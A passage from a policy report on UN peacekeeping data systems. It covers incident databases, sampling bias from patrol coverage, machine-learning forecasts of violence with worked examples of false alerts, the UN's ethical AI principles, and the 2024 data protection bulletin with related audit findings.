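Sarfati found no clear results for the protection of civilians by 2023. Since then, the UN's project pages have described new modules, procedures and training, but they do not report how many warnings led to a patrol or how quickly troops arrived. An article on the United Nations University website criticised earlier reporting for the same reason. The mission in Darfur had counted 2,667 protection patrols in three months, yet nobody could establish whether any had saved a life. The Secretary-General's 2025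 report likewise says MONUSCO responded to 832 early-warning alerts in two Congolese provinces but does not describe the results. Unite Aware could provide better evidence because it can store the time of a warning and track the patrol that follows.

### Errors, duplicates and private spreadsheets

In Mali, the JOC's regional offices counted the people affected by an incident in different ways. Some counted only the survivors of violence, while others also counted the attackers. Some logged peaceful demonstrations as threats to civilians but left out armed men who had come to frighten a village. A difference between two regions on a chart could therefore come from how their offices recorded incidents.

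In late 2022, UN headquarters told the military and police to use SAGE instead of their own databases. The Mali mission then set up a committee of the JOC, military intelligence, analysts and protection specialists, which met three times a week to check the entries. The data became more reliable, but the work took a lot of time, and the mission closed a year later. In Congo, staff logged hundreds of incidents a day, and in 2023 one officer managed the data. Even 200 entries in an eight-hour day would leave that officer less than two and a half minutes for each.

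Missions also lacked skilled staff. Military officers often served in the JOC for only six months, and section heads said they could not spare staff for a two-day course. Some missions left information management to UN volunteers, who were too junior to change how other offices worked. The UN had no common system for checking the data across missions.

Offices also continued to keep the separate records that Martin-Brûlé had described in 2020. The military had its own analysis database, and the human rights, child protection, security and mine-clearance staff each had one too. Some of this separation is right, since a witness to a killing should not have their testimony stored in a database that hundreds of soldiers can open. But in 2023 the UN had no agreed procedure for deciding which human rights information should go into SAGE, so the map could lack some of the most carefully checked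 reports of abuse.

Staff also exchanged information in Word files, Excel sheets and emails, and some kept it on personal devices, so their data could leave with them. The problem continued after Unite Aware began to spread. The observer group in Kashmir built its own mapping tool in 2025, when tension between India and Pakistan rose, according to the UN Department of Peace Operations' *8th Progress Report* (2026). This was sensible in an emergency, but the group was due to receive Unite Aware the following year and would have to combine the two or abandon one.

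Both International Peace Institute studies rely heavily on anonymous interviews with UN officials, and much of their detail comes from Mali. Some of the problems may have eased since 2023. The Secretary-General reported in 2025 that missions were standardising how they reported injuries and testing mobile tools for collecting patrol data. He gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data has improved.

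### How patrols shape the map

Careful checking can correct recorded incidents but can't fill in missing ones. Kroeker, Meiske and colleagues (2023) explain in *Peace Operation Data* that gaps do little harm if they occur at random, but can mislead an analyst if they depend on the place or the event. Missions' records have gaps that depend on place, because staff hear more about places near bases, on good roads or with telephone coverage.

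Suppose a mission covers two districts with equal populations. The valley district has a UN base and a paved road, and the hill district has neither. The mission learns of 80 per cent of the attacks in the valley and 20 per cent of those in the hills.

| In one month | Valley | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that happened | 20 | 40 |
| Share the mission learns of | 80% | 20% |
| Attacks in SAGE | 16 | 8 |
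| Days of patrolling | 80 | 10 |
| Recorded attacks per ten patrol days | 2 | 8 |

The valley looks twice as dangerous as the hills on the map, although the hills had twice as many attacks. A commander who trusts the map moves patrols from the hills to the valley. The mission might then learn of 90 per cent of the attacks in the valley and 10 per cent of those in the hills. If the violence stays the same, SAGE will show 18 attacks in the valley and four in the hills the next month. The valley now looks four and a half times as dangerous, which seems to confirm the commander's decision. Forecasting software trained on these entries would reproduce the error.

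Unite Aware can help here because it stores records of both patrols and incidents. Dividing the recorded attacks by the days of patrolling, as in the table's last row, shows that the hills need attention. But patrols may prevent attacks in the valley, and the few that go to the hills may be responding to reports of trouble, which would make the hills look worse than they are. The rate is therefore more useful for deciding where to send someone to look than for measuring danger.

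A second list of attacks gives a better estimate. If a clinic in the hills knows of 15 attacks and SAGE contains three of them, the mission is probably learning of about a fifth. Dividing the eight recorded attacks by one fifth gives 40, the true number in this example. The method works only if the clinic and the mission learn of attacks independently. If both hear about attacks from the same traders, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

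The same bias can create false trends over time. The UN cut the spending ceiling of its mission in South Sudan by 15 per cent in the 2025–26 budget year, from $1,186 million to $1,008 million. If a mission that used to record 20 of 40 attacks has to close a base and records only 16 of the next 40, its chart will show violence falling by a fifth even though the number of attacks has not changed. A government that wants the mission to leave could cite that chart in the Security Council.

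Host States and armed groups can also directly influence the map by restricting patrols. In the same 2025 report, the Secretary-General listed blocked patrol routes and denied access among the restrictions that missions still faced. In Congo, the M23 rebels limited MONUSCO's movements in the areas they controlled. If soldiers burn a village and then keep patrols away for a month, the attack may never be recorded in SAGE, and analysts who do not know that patrols were blocked may think the district is quiet.

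The module for South Sudan brings this problem into the software, since it supports the process through which national authorities approve patrols. An orderly procedure may reduce arguments at checkpoints, but it also gives the government advance notice of where the mission intends to look. If the mission kept every request, delay and refusal in the system, analysts could mark the roads that patrols had asked to use and could not, so that users would not mistake a blank area on the map for a safe one.

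## Forecasting violence and using AI in missions

Unite Aware maps where a mission has recorded violence. Forecasting software uses the same records to estimate where violence will come next, so that a patrol can get there first. Researchers have urged the UN to build such software, but most of the missions' warning tools still rely on staff judgement. The UN has tried AI on other work, including monitoring social media and analysing peace talks.

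### From incident records to a list of villages

*Predict and prevent*, by Duursma and Karlsrud, defines predictive peacekeeping as the use of analytic tools to forecast when and where armed violence will occur. The definition also requires a change in how mission leaders act on the forecasts, especially in where they send their people.

The main input is SAGE, whose entries include events that may come before an attack, such as troop movements. Analysts can add rainfall, road conditions, market days and news reports. They then divide the country into villages or grid squares, and time into weeks.

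Each row in the table covers one place in one week. A row might show that a village had two cattle thefts in the past month, a new army checkpoint and no UN patrol for 19 days, and that gunmen attacked it the following week. A machine-learning program uses several years of these rows to derive rules about which conditions tended to precede attacks. Analysts should then test the program on later weeks, because testing it on the weeks used to train it would overstate its accuracy.

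The program gives every place a score each week. Analysts rank the places by score, and commanders decide which of the highest-ranked ones to patrol.

The size of the places on the list affects how useful it is. A grid square 55 kilometres wide covers about 3,000 square kilometres, far more than one patrol can watch. A patrol can use smaller squares to decide where to go, but attacks in any one of them are so rare that the program has few examples to learn from.

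### How accurate forecasts have been

Duursma and Karlsrud give no accuracy figures for a model trained on SAGE, so evidence has to come from other data. One of the most relevant tests took place in Liberia, which had a UN mission at the time. Robert Blair, Christopher Blattman and Alexandra Hartman surveyed about 240 rural communities in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They trained models to predict local violence in 2010 from conditions in 2008. They then made their forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data, so they could not adjust the models to fit the results.

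They published the results in 2017. Their measure was the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen community that suffers violence than to a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their models scored between 0.65 and 0.74, depending on how they defined violence, which is clearly better than chance. But the violence included riots, murders and lynchings, and the forecasts were for two years ahead, so the results don't show how well such models would help a commander plan next week's patrols against a militia.

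A model can also score well by listing the places that gunmen attacked last month, because violence tends to recur in the same places, but the commander already knows where those attacks happened. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who used more than four million newspaper articles to forecast conflict in whole countries, call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". A mission should therefore compare any model with a plain list of last month's attacks, and buy the model only if it does better.

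Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, a public system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict for countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres wide. In 2025 they described a competition in which teams had to forecast a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, instead of a single figure. Forecasts of this kind suit planners better because a district where the most likely number of deaths is zero may still have a small chance of a massacre.

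More capable AI should improve these scores, but some attacks will remain unpredictable because a militia commander may decide on one the night before and tell nobody.

### A hundred alerts and twenty patrols

Suppose a mission watches 1,000 places and armed groups will attack 10 of them next week. A model flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990.

| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total |
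|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This model would score 0.85 on the measure used in Liberia, better than the real ones. Yet 99 of its 107 alerts are false, because places that will not be attacked outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts. An alert is about 7 per cent likely to be right, but an officer who hears that the model catches 80 per cent of attacks could easily assume the figure is 80 per cent.

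The commander has 20 patrols. If they go to 20 random places among the 1,000, they will reach an average of 0.2 places that armed groups are about to attack. If they go to 20 of the flagged places, they will reach an average of 1.5, more than seven times as many, but 18 or 19 of the patrols will still find nothing. Troops who do not expect this may stop trusting the list within a month. The comparison also overstates the model's benefit, since no competent commander sends patrols at random.

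Telephoning local contacts before the patrols leave would help more than a slightly better model. Four liaison assistants, each making five or six calls a day, could check all 107 places in a working week. Suppose the calls leave 20 places that still look dangerous, including 6 of the 8 real targets. The 20 patrols could then reach 6 of the 10 threatened places. In this example, the calls add more than the software did, but without the software the assistants would have had to call all 1,000 places, which they could not do in a week.

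People need a phone to make these calls, and young, urban and better-off people are more likely to have one. MONUSCO has given SIM cards to its liaison assistants and to local security committees, according to Duursma and Karlsrud, but some areas have no signal. If a mission took a lack of calls to mean that an area was safe, it would drop the areas without signal from its list.

### The alert-response gap

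Duursma and Karlsrud cite a UN inspection that found missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians. A patrol that arrives that late can help the wounded, record what happened and perhaps discourage a second attack, but it is too late to stop the first.

That figure measures response time after an attack, when the need to act is clearest. If a mission took as long to act on a forecast issued at eight on Monday morning, soldiers would arrive in the early hours of Thursday. Even an accurate forecast would not prevent an attack before then.

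A 2014 evaluation by the UN's internal oversight office found an even larger gap. Missions responded immediately to 101, or 20 per cent, of the 507 incidents involving civilians that the Secretary-General reported between 2010 and 2013. Slow responses were therefore common before missions had SAGE, even when missions knew about an incident and reported it to New York.

Duursma and Karlsrud attribute the gap to the size of the territory and the difficulty of reaching parts of it. That explains much of it in eastern Congo or in South Sudan's rainy season, but not why no peacekeepers went to the hotel in Juba in 2016, which was close to their base. The oversight office also found that contingents consulted their own capitals and disagreed about when they could use force. Forecasts can give troops more time to reach distant places, but they do little when a battalion's government does not want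 it to fight.

A forecast might even make it easier for a commander to hesitate. He has to explain why the mission did not respond to an attack, but he can say that an alert was probably false, and in the invented example he would be right 93 times out of 100. Missions would do better to agree beforehand on a simple response to every alert, such as a telephone call within the hour, and on what further evidence would require them to send a patrol.

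In September 2025, Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, proposed using AI to help analyse data and "to assess the effectiveness of our responses through time" (Global Issues, *Peacekeeping*, 2025). Assessing responses is arguably the better place to begin than forecasting, because it requires only the times of warnings and patrols, which Unite Aware can already store.

### Objections to forecasting

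Patrols produce many of the reports that a model learns from, so its forecasts may keep leading patrols back to the same districts. Duursma and Karlsrud point to evidence for this from Darfur, in western Sudan, where a comparison with media reports suggested that the UN's records were less complete in areas without peacekeepers. They recommend adding media reports and the accounts of local liaison assistants to the data. A mission could also send a few patrols each week to places that the model has not flagged. If those patrols keep finding unreported attacks, the analysts know that the model is underestimating the risk there. However, a patrol sent to check the model cannot protect a village that the model ranks as high-risk.

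Attackers may also respond to a patrol on one market road by robbing travellers on another, in which case the mission's figures for the first road will improve while civilians are no safer. Most experiments in which police concentrated patrols on small, high-crime areas found that little crime moved elsewhere. Missions can take only limited reassurance from this, because a militia on motorcycles that wants cattle or revenge can cross a district more easily than a street robber can change neighbourhoods.

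With almost no extra resources, a mission could test whether patrols displace attacks, because it cannot visit every flagged place anyway. It could choose by lot among places with similar scores, then count attacks in the places it visited, the places it did not and their neighbours. A commander with 20 patrols and 107 alerts must leave out 87 places however they are chosen, so choosing by lot is less callous than it may seem. The lottery should cover only places that staff have no good reason to rank. It would also solve another problem, since a patrol that attackers saw and avoided looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

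Mission leaders have their own reason to dislike forecasts. A mission that left 87 alerts a week unanswered would accumulate more than 4,500 in a year. Most would be false, but after a massacre a journalist or a national parliament would look for the one that had correctly warned of it. Leaders may then prefer not to have the list, or may set the threshold so high that the model flags almost nothing. It would be fairer to record how many patrols were available and why each went where it did, so that investigators could judge the decision by what the commander knew at the time. Families of the dead may find that record an inadequate answer, and sometimes they will be right, because a commander can use a shortage of patrols as an excuse for not using the ones he had.

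The list itself can endanger people because it names villages that the UN considers exposed and, by omission, reveals where the mission does not expect to be. Duursma and Karlsrud warn that hackers might steal such data or alter it to change how the mission sees events. An armed group could also mislead the mission without hacking, by having friends report false sightings in the north for a month and then attacking in the south. Limiting access reduces the risk of theft, but it also keeps the forecast from the field officers who could spot a false sighting. Duursma and Karlsrud acknowledge that they cannot fully satisfy both aims.

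A forecast may also list villages that the host State's army is likely to attack. The mission can hardly share that list with the government, even though the government is responsible for protecting those villages and would want to know why it was not receiving the list.

Duursma and Karlsrud also worry that staff will lose their knowledge of the country. Budget cuts have already reduced face-to-face meetings, and an incident report records only part of what a liaison assistant learns in informal conversation. They want forecasts to supplement local networks, not replace them. A budget committee may be tempted to replace the networks anyway, because a software licence costs less than forty salaries and the loss of local knowledge does not appear in the accounts.

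### What missions use now

Much of the missions' routine early warning does not use machine learning. In Congo, staff use a risk framework to assess coming threats to civilians, and the mission in the Central African Republic keeps a matrix of flashpoints. The UN's former mission in Darfur ran a Community Alert Network, whose locally recruited assistants gathered warnings from village security committees. Duursma and Karlsrud describe some of these tools as very good. Experts can explain why they are worried about a place, which a commander may find more persuasive than a model's risk score.

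Since 2019 UN staff have had access to First Alert, a service from the American company Dataminr that detects crises but does not predict them. It uses AI to search public posts and other open sources for signs that something has just happened, and it can alert staff to a bombing in a capital within minutes. It probably works less well in rural South Sudan, where few people are online.

Social-media analysis has gone beyond the trial stage. Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2022) wrote that UN agencies regularly used machine learning on social networks and news media to study people's attitudes and intentions. In Somalia, the UN's Innovation Cell used it to find influential accounts, false news and popular topics. The cell also analysed voices from radio broadcasts for signs of tension or violence. Radio reaches people without internet access, so this partly corrects the bias towards people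 who are online, though callers to a phone-in still need a telephone and the confidence to speak on air. Callers may also expect their neighbours to hear them but not expect the UN to store what they said.

The UN has tested more ambitious tools in peace talks. In a trial in Libya, it used a service from the American company Remesh that processes large online conversations as they happen. Officials used it to hear from people who had no seat at the negotiations, but replies came only from those with a phone, a connection and enough trust in the UN to answer.

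Arana-Catania and his colleagues ran their own pilot on talks about Yemen, working with an organisation that supported the UN envoy through informal talks alongside the official ones. The mediators had 177,789 words of notes from 14 sessions in 2018 and 2019, taken in Arabic and translated into English. They struggled to remember who had said what over two years and to tell whether the parties were moving closer together.

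The team built one set of tools to sort the notes into topics, including topics nobody had defined in advance, and another to measure how far apart the parties stood on each one. The team met the mediators every two weeks and changed the tools in response to their comments. The talks stopped at about the time the project ended, so the mediators never used the tools on new sessions. Their feedback showed that the tools could make old notes easier to search, but it did not show that the tools had brought an agreement closer.

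Today's language models could read all the notes at once and would work much better than the software of 2022, but the notes themselves would have the same weaknesses. A note-taker had condensed each speech and a translator had translated it, so a measured shift in a party's position might reflect a change of wording by either of them. The delegates had also spoken in confidence. A party that learned that software was scoring its willingness to compromise might change what it said to influence the score.

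Translation is probably the least controversial use of AI. In its 2026 report, the United Nations' Special Committee encouraged the Secretariat to explore technology to help staff communicate with each other and with local people. For protecting civilians, it put language assistants first and simultaneous translation technology second, "where necessary". ASIFU's shortage of Tamasheq and Bambara interpreters shows why missions want such help. But translation software tends to be weakest in languages with few written texts, which are often the languages of the villages at risk. If it translates "they came" as "they are coming", the mission may send a patrol to the wrong place.

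The Committee mentioned using translation technology both to deliver the mission's messages and to collect information. A device that records a villager's words to translate them is therefore also an intelligence sensor, and the villager should know whether it keeps the recording. In the same report, the Committee asked for more women translators to speak with victims of sexual violence, and wanted both the translator and the main contact to be women where appropriate. A translation app cannot do that job, because the victim also needs someone she can trust.

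Language models could also summarise the many reports that offices send to headquarters every day. This would save hours of reading, but a summary that dropped the words "according to one witness" would present an unconfirmed claim as a finding. Staff would also need to know whether the text was sent outside the UN's systems to a company's servers. Links to the original reports would let analysts check the sentences that matter.

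### The UN's own rules on AI

The heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI in September 2022. The principles apply across the UN system, including peacekeeping missions. They require that AI be used for a defined purpose and only in ways that are necessary and proportionate to it. They also require fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. In 2024 the UN system added a framework for a model policy, which each organisation can adapt to its own work.

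The principle on human oversight matters most for forecasting. As a rule, UN organisations must not hand life-and-death decisions to AI. A commander who sends his 20 patrols to the top 20 places in the forecast every week, without ever changing the list, has in practice let the software decide which villages go without protection. A mission can check for this by counting how often commanders depart from the ranking and reading their reasons. If they never depart from it, there is no human oversight in practice.

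Transparency is harder to reconcile with forecasting violence. The principles call for telling people when AI informs a decision that affects their rights. A mission cannot tell a village that it ranked 140th without the armed men nearby finding out. It could still explain publicly that it uses forecasts, what kinds of data go into them, and that a low score does not mean a place is safe.

The principles also require that a person or an organisation always be responsible for a decision based on AI. The 2019 peacekeeping-intelligence policy already provides a chain of responsibility for forecasts that feed into a mission's intelligence cycle, running from the analyst to the head of mission and finally the Secretary-General. The UN's 2024 policy on personal data helps less here, because a ranked list of villages may contain no names.

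In 2026 the Special Committee asked the Secretariat to study the potential of AI, with its risks and opportunities, for "enhancing the safety and security of personnel". The Committee did not mention the safety of civilians in this request. The study would clearly cover a model that predicts bombs on convoy routes, but it would cover one that predicts raids on villages only if peacekeepers were also in danger. The Committee set no deadline for the study, although it wanted an update on the digital strategy before its next session.

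The limited request may reflect a compromise. Every government can agree to protect peacekeepers, but a forecast of attacks on civilians may implicate one of the governments negotiating the text. In another paragraph, the Committee encourages missions to improve their understanding of all patterns of civilian harm through an "evidence-driven approach". That paragraph does not mention AI, but a mission that wanted to test forecasting to protect civilians could cite it.

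The Committee also noted that some staff lack basic computer skills, and it asked for training at every level. Training may matter more than any principle, because an officer without those skills is unlikely to ask how many of the model's alerts were false.

### The 2026 review and the Security Council

The Secretary-General's review of peace operations came out of the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. According to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*, the departments for peace operations and for political affairs led the writing, and the report went to the Assembly and the Council on 20 August 2026. António Guterres presented it to the Assembly six days later and put technology under "readiness", the seventh of eight areas for change. He called for "closing our technology and capability gaps"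 and for studying more mobile missions. In his opening remarks, he mentioned AI only as a danger, in connection with autonomous weapons.

Two outside experts, Atuahene and Druet, had asked the review to set out a vision for technology in missions and to help missions lead on standards for its responsible use. *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations*, their background paper for a 2025 peacekeeping forum, argued that decisions about data governance, partnerships and digital inclusion would shape how people in conflicts see the missions. Closing a gap is a narrower aim, because a mission can acquire the latest equipment without deciding who may use its data.

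The review contains 15 priorities and 47 recommendations, and analysts doubt that the UN will carry out many of them. *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver for Africa* (2026), from the South Africa-based Institute for Security Studies, cites the lack of a follow-up mechanism, the shortage of money and the arrival in January 2027 of a new Secretary-General, who may have other plans. It adds that the UN carried out little of the comparable 2015 review.

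The review's proposal for formal agreements among the Council, the Secretariat and the host State, setting out what each must do and what a mission is for, could affect missions' use of AI more than its passages on technology do. Such an agreement could settle whether a mission may forecast attacks by the national army and who may see the results. It could also give the government a chance to forbid such forecasts. The Institute for Security Studies reports criticism that these agreements would put the host's interests first, and thinks the review does not adequately address governments' growing control over missions.

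The Security Council took up AI more directly on 2 September, when it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. A week later, *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argued that the Council still lacked regular access to technical experts and lagged behind the rest of the UN in using AI for prevention, mediation and peace operations. The center recommended regular briefings and closer attention to AI in the Council's work on individual countries. It considered a new formal committee unrealistic because the five permanent members do not agree enough to create one.

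The informal expert group that first met on 18 November partly fills the first gap. Because it is informal, it can share knowledge without the permanent members having to agree on a mandate, but it cannot instruct missions.

Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. According to a UN News story on allAfrica, members were also due to consider whether new tools could help with early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. Most of Guterres's warnings, however, concerned war and the companies behind the technology. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he named three dangers: AI in targeting and other military work, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by commerce and rivalry between States. He wanted common methods for assessing the risks of the most advanced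 systems, with independent oversight. He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, days after about 100 countries had failed to start negotiations in Geneva.

Guterres told the Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He was speaking about the use of force, but a mission leader could misuse a forecast in the same way, by pointing to a low score after an attack. Guterres also said that the companies that build AI must be accountable. If a mission buys its forecasts, its contract would therefore need to let the UN inspect the model, test it on the mission's own data and keep the results if the company loses the work.

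In an earlier Council debate, Guyana proposed using AI to support peacekeeping mandates and to monitor whether States carry out resolutions, and Slovenia suggested regular briefings, according to the Stimson Center. The Council could combine the two proposals when it next renews a mission's mandate by asking how many warnings the mission received, how many it acted on and how long the soldiers took to arrive.

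## The 2024 data protection policy and who answers for harm

Drones, incident databases and forecasting software store information about people who live near a mission. In many countries, a company that mishandled such information could face a regulator's fine or a lawsuit. A UN mission normally faces neither, so these people depend on rules the UN writes for itself and on its willingness to compensate them for harm.

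### Why national data laws seldom reach the UN

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a 1946 treaty that more than 160 States have joined, gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it. The treaty also makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable. A national data protection authority therefore cannot inspect a mission's servers, fine the mission or order it to delete a file.

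Mali passed a data protection law in May 2013, a few weeks before MINUSMA began work. Missions promise in their status-of-forces agreements to respect local law, so a Malian lawyer could have argued that MINUSMA should follow the new statute. But no Malian court or regulator could have forced the mission to comply.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) faces the same obstacle, and in 2019 the EU's regulators acknowledged that it leaves the immunities of international organisations intact. The regulation still affects the UN indirectly, because a European company or charity that sends personal data to the UN must satisfy its rules on transfers to international organisations. This gives the UN a practical reason to keep credible rules of its own.

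The UN's immunity does not cover everyone who works for it. A company that flies drones for a mission remains subject to the law of its home country, and a contingent's home government can apply its own rules to its soldiers.

### From voluntary principles to binding rules

In 1990 the General Assembly adopted guidelines on computerised files of personal data and asked international organisations to follow them too. The UN's own organisations did not agree on common principles until 11 October 2018. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* covered ten subjects, from the purpose of using data to accountability, but only "encouraged" organisations to adhere to them. They also let an organisation use data on any legal basis it had identified itself, so it could justify almost any use.

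A hacking case soon tested this approach. In 2019 intruders entered dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, including some belonging to the human rights office. The UN did not announce the breach, and most staff learned of it only when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation that covers crises, reported it in January 2020. Under the GDPR, a company must normally report a breach that may harm people to its regulator within 72 hours.

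Secretary-General António Guterres signed a binding data protection policy on 13 March 2024, which the United Nations (2024) published as bulletin ST/SGB/2024/3. Some UN websites and job notices still cite it as ST/SGB/2024/1, its number before the UN reissued it in June for technical reasons. The bulletin covers the whole Secretariat, "at Headquarters and away from Headquarters", including its peace operations. It does not govern aid agencies such as the UN refugee agency, which have their own data rules.

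### Whose data the bulletin protects

Personal data means information in any form that relates to "an identified or identifiable natural person". People are identifiable if someone could work out who they are, directly or indirectly, with the expertise, time and other data likely to be available. An image can therefore be personal data even if no face is visible. For example, if a person is standing outside the only house with a blue roof, the neighbours could identify them, and so could anyone able to question the neighbours.

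The bulletin also covers "non-personal data in a sensitive context", meaning information that is not about an identifiable person but may still, because of the setting, "put certain individuals and groups at risk of harm". The definition names vulnerable or marginalised people, such as children, among those groups. The coordinates of a displaced community would qualify, as would a software forecast of the villages most likely to be attacked.

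The bulletin also covers sensitive non-personal data, which few data laws do. The GDPR, for example, covers only personal data. But the bulletin protects non-personal data less strongly. Its principles apply to such data only "insofar as they are applicable in the circumstances", and the right to ask what the UN holds belongs only to individuals whose personal data it has, so the residents of a camp cannot use it to ask who has seen the camp's coordinates.

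The bulletin separately lists "sensitive personal data", which includes ethnic origin, political opinions, health and biometric data. The list does not include records that someone witnessed a crime or spoke to the UN, though in a war this may be the most dangerous detail in their file. Such records should still get extra scrutiny, because the bulletin requires a risk assessment whenever data could seriously harm someone.

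### What a mission may do with it

A mission needs at least one of seven legal bases before it uses personal data. The bases are consent, an agreement with the person or for their benefit, someone's vital interests, an investigation or the administration of justice, a UN mandate or official function, an agreement with a third party that protects the data equally well, and an "overriding legitimate interest" of the UN.

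A mission's mandate will usually be enough to justify collecting data without consent. A mission that the Security Council has told to protect civilians, for example, can film a road without asking the people who walk along it. This is defensible because the bulletin requires consent to be "freely given", and a villager facing armed peacekeepers may not feel free to refuse. But a mandate can also authorise collecting data on thousands of people who have never heard of it. Most of the limits on collection therefore have to come from the bulletin's other principles.

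The head of each entity (in the field, the head of mission) is the "data steward" and must specify the purpose in advance. The data must be relevant and limited to what that purpose requires. For example, a crew filming a road to look for bombs should not use the zoom lens to follow a woman home. The mission must keep the data as accurate as possible, protect it from loss and unauthorised access, and follow the UN's existing rules on confidential records. It should also tell people about its use of their data "as appropriate and whenever possible".

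Under the bulletin, a mission may keep personal data only as long as the purpose of the data requires, unless the UN's rules on archives call for preservation. The bulletin sets no fixed retention period, but a mission must set up a process for periodically deleting both personal data and sensitive non-personal data.

Stewards must also review all their data activities at least every three years. They must carry out a full impact assessment when an activity involves sensitive data of either kind, large amounts of personal data, extensive merging of data sets, or artificial intelligence. Unite Aware, which joins incident reports to patrol routes and live video, would need one for several of these reasons. The assessment must consider not using the data at all.

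### Transfers, leaks and complaints

The bulletin sets two different standards for transfers outside the UN. Its principles permit a transfer "only provided that" the recipient protects personal data at least as well as the bulletin does. Under the more detailed section on transfers, the steward is to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure this. A mission that obtained a written promise from an army with a poor record could claim to have made reasonable efforts, but it could hardly claim that the army gave equivalent protection. The stricter wording should prevail for personal data because it is a condition of the transfer, while the other passage describes how the steward meets that condition.

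If data leaks, the steward must inform the Secretariat's chief data protection officer and its technology office, and record every confirmed breach in a register. The steward notifies the people concerned "when appropriate", with no deadline. A mission may have good reason to wait, because a message about a leaked witness list could expose a witness whose phone a militia has taken. The bulletin also sets no deadline for telling the chief officer, though one would not carry that risk. It also does not require the mission to warn a community whose location has leaked, because the duty to notify applies only to people whose personal data the UN holds.

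Individuals can ask whether the UN has data about them and can request a copy, a correction or deletion. They can also ask the UN to stop or restrict its use of the data. They apply through a central channel that the chief officer runs, and must show that the request is "well founded". The officer passes the request to the steward, who in a mission is the head of mission, so the head of mission decides on complaints about the mission.

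The steward may refuse a request solely because the data serves one of twelve purposes, including judicial cooperation, misconduct inquiries, internal audits, and the monitoring of human rights violations. Some refusals protect other people. Otherwise, an army officer could ask a mission's investigators what information they held about him and learn who had provided it.

The steward must refuse a request, with no review, if the Security Council, the General Assembly or one of their subsidiary organs directly determined how the UN uses the data. The bulletin gives sanctions bodies and criminal tribunals as examples. UN lawyers generally regard peacekeeping missions as subsidiary organs of the Council too, so a mission that wanted to avoid a complaint could argue, on a literal reading, that nothing it does is open to complaint. That cannot be the intention, because the bulletin covers field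 activities and makes their heads responsible for answering requests.

After any other refusal, the applicant has 30 days to ask the Data Protection and Privacy Committee for a review. The Secretary-General's chief of staff appoints the committee's members, who are UN staff and serve independently. They make a recommendation, and the UN's head of management makes the final decision. Staff members may then be able to appeal to the UN's internal tribunals. Outsiders can use only any settlement procedure provided in their contract with the UN or in a "separate administrative issuance". Villagers have no contract with the UN, so they would depend on such an issuance. The bulletin does not provide for compensation.

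### Soldiers, police and the copy that goes home

The bulletin does not mention troops or police contingents, but it defines a data processor as "anyone" who handles the data on the steward's behalf or under the steward's direction. That definition is wide enough to include a contingent's drone crew on a mission task or a UN police officer who enters a name in the incident database.

The policy's means of enforcement suit UN staff better than soldiers. The UN monitors compliance through its agreements with senior officials and staff appraisals, neither of which covers rank-and-file soldiers in infantry battalions. It can only ask a soldier's government to send him home or punish him.

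The policy covers data processed "by or on behalf of the Secretariat". It does not cover data on a contingent's own computers that the home government uses for its own purposes, such as a copy an army keeps for its national archive. The 2019 peacekeeping-intelligence policy is meant to close this gap through agreements that hold contributors to the UN's standard for sensor data. Villagers are not parties to these agreements, so they can rely on them only if the UN enforces them.

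### What the auditors have found

The Secretariat has created an Office of Data Protection and Privacy to support the chief officer. The office was still recruiting in early 2025, and the duties in a job notice that closed that February, *Data Protection and Privacy Officer*, included helping to develop the central channel for individuals' requests. This suggests that the channel was not complete eleven months after Guterres signed the bulletin.

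The UN human rights office, which holds some of the Organization's most sensitive files, advertised a post to put the policy into practice. According to UN Talent's copy of the notice, *Data Protection and Privacy Officer (TJO)*, applications closed on 7 October 2024 and the post would last only until 31 December, subject to funding. Even someone who started the day after the deadline would have had about 12 weeks to write procedures, review data and train staff.

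The UN's internal oversight office, OIOS, may audit compliance with the bulletin, and its recent audits show that some mission systems are far from complying. The most relevant, *Audit of Field Support Suite operations* (2026), examined a set of applications that more than 40 missions and offices use for tasks such as moving staff and assigning aircraft. Nobody had classified the data by sensitivity or assessed the privacy risks of changes to the system. The register that should state how long to keep the data was blank, so some records might be kept far too long and others lost too soon.

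The auditors also found 14 active accounts without usernames. Some users could submit a request in a colleague's name and then approve it themselves, including requests for aircraft. The technology office accepted the recommendation to help the system's owners follow the rules. The audit covered January 2023 to April 2025, so some of the failings predate the bulletin, but the auditors measured them against requirements that already existed. The suite mainly serves UN operations and is not a repository for drone footage or witness statements.

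A smaller system in South Sudan bore more directly on local people's interests. OIOS's *Audit of special investigations unit operations* (2026) examined the UNMISS team that investigates thefts, accidents and damage, partly to protect the mission against outside claims. The team kept its cases in a spreadsheet-based system, and every user could delete them. Ten former investigators and security officers still had access, some of whom had left as early as 2022. The team had asked for a modern system, but the UN lacked the money. It promised to tighten access within three months and to look for a shared system by the end of 2026.

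*Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) lists no 2025 audit with drones or data protection in its title. The closest were audits of cybersecurity, secure communications in Somalia and remote monitoring of camp equipment in Abyei. A 2025 UN budget report gives utilisation rates for the organisation's drones from 2019 to 2024, but these do not show who kept the pictures.

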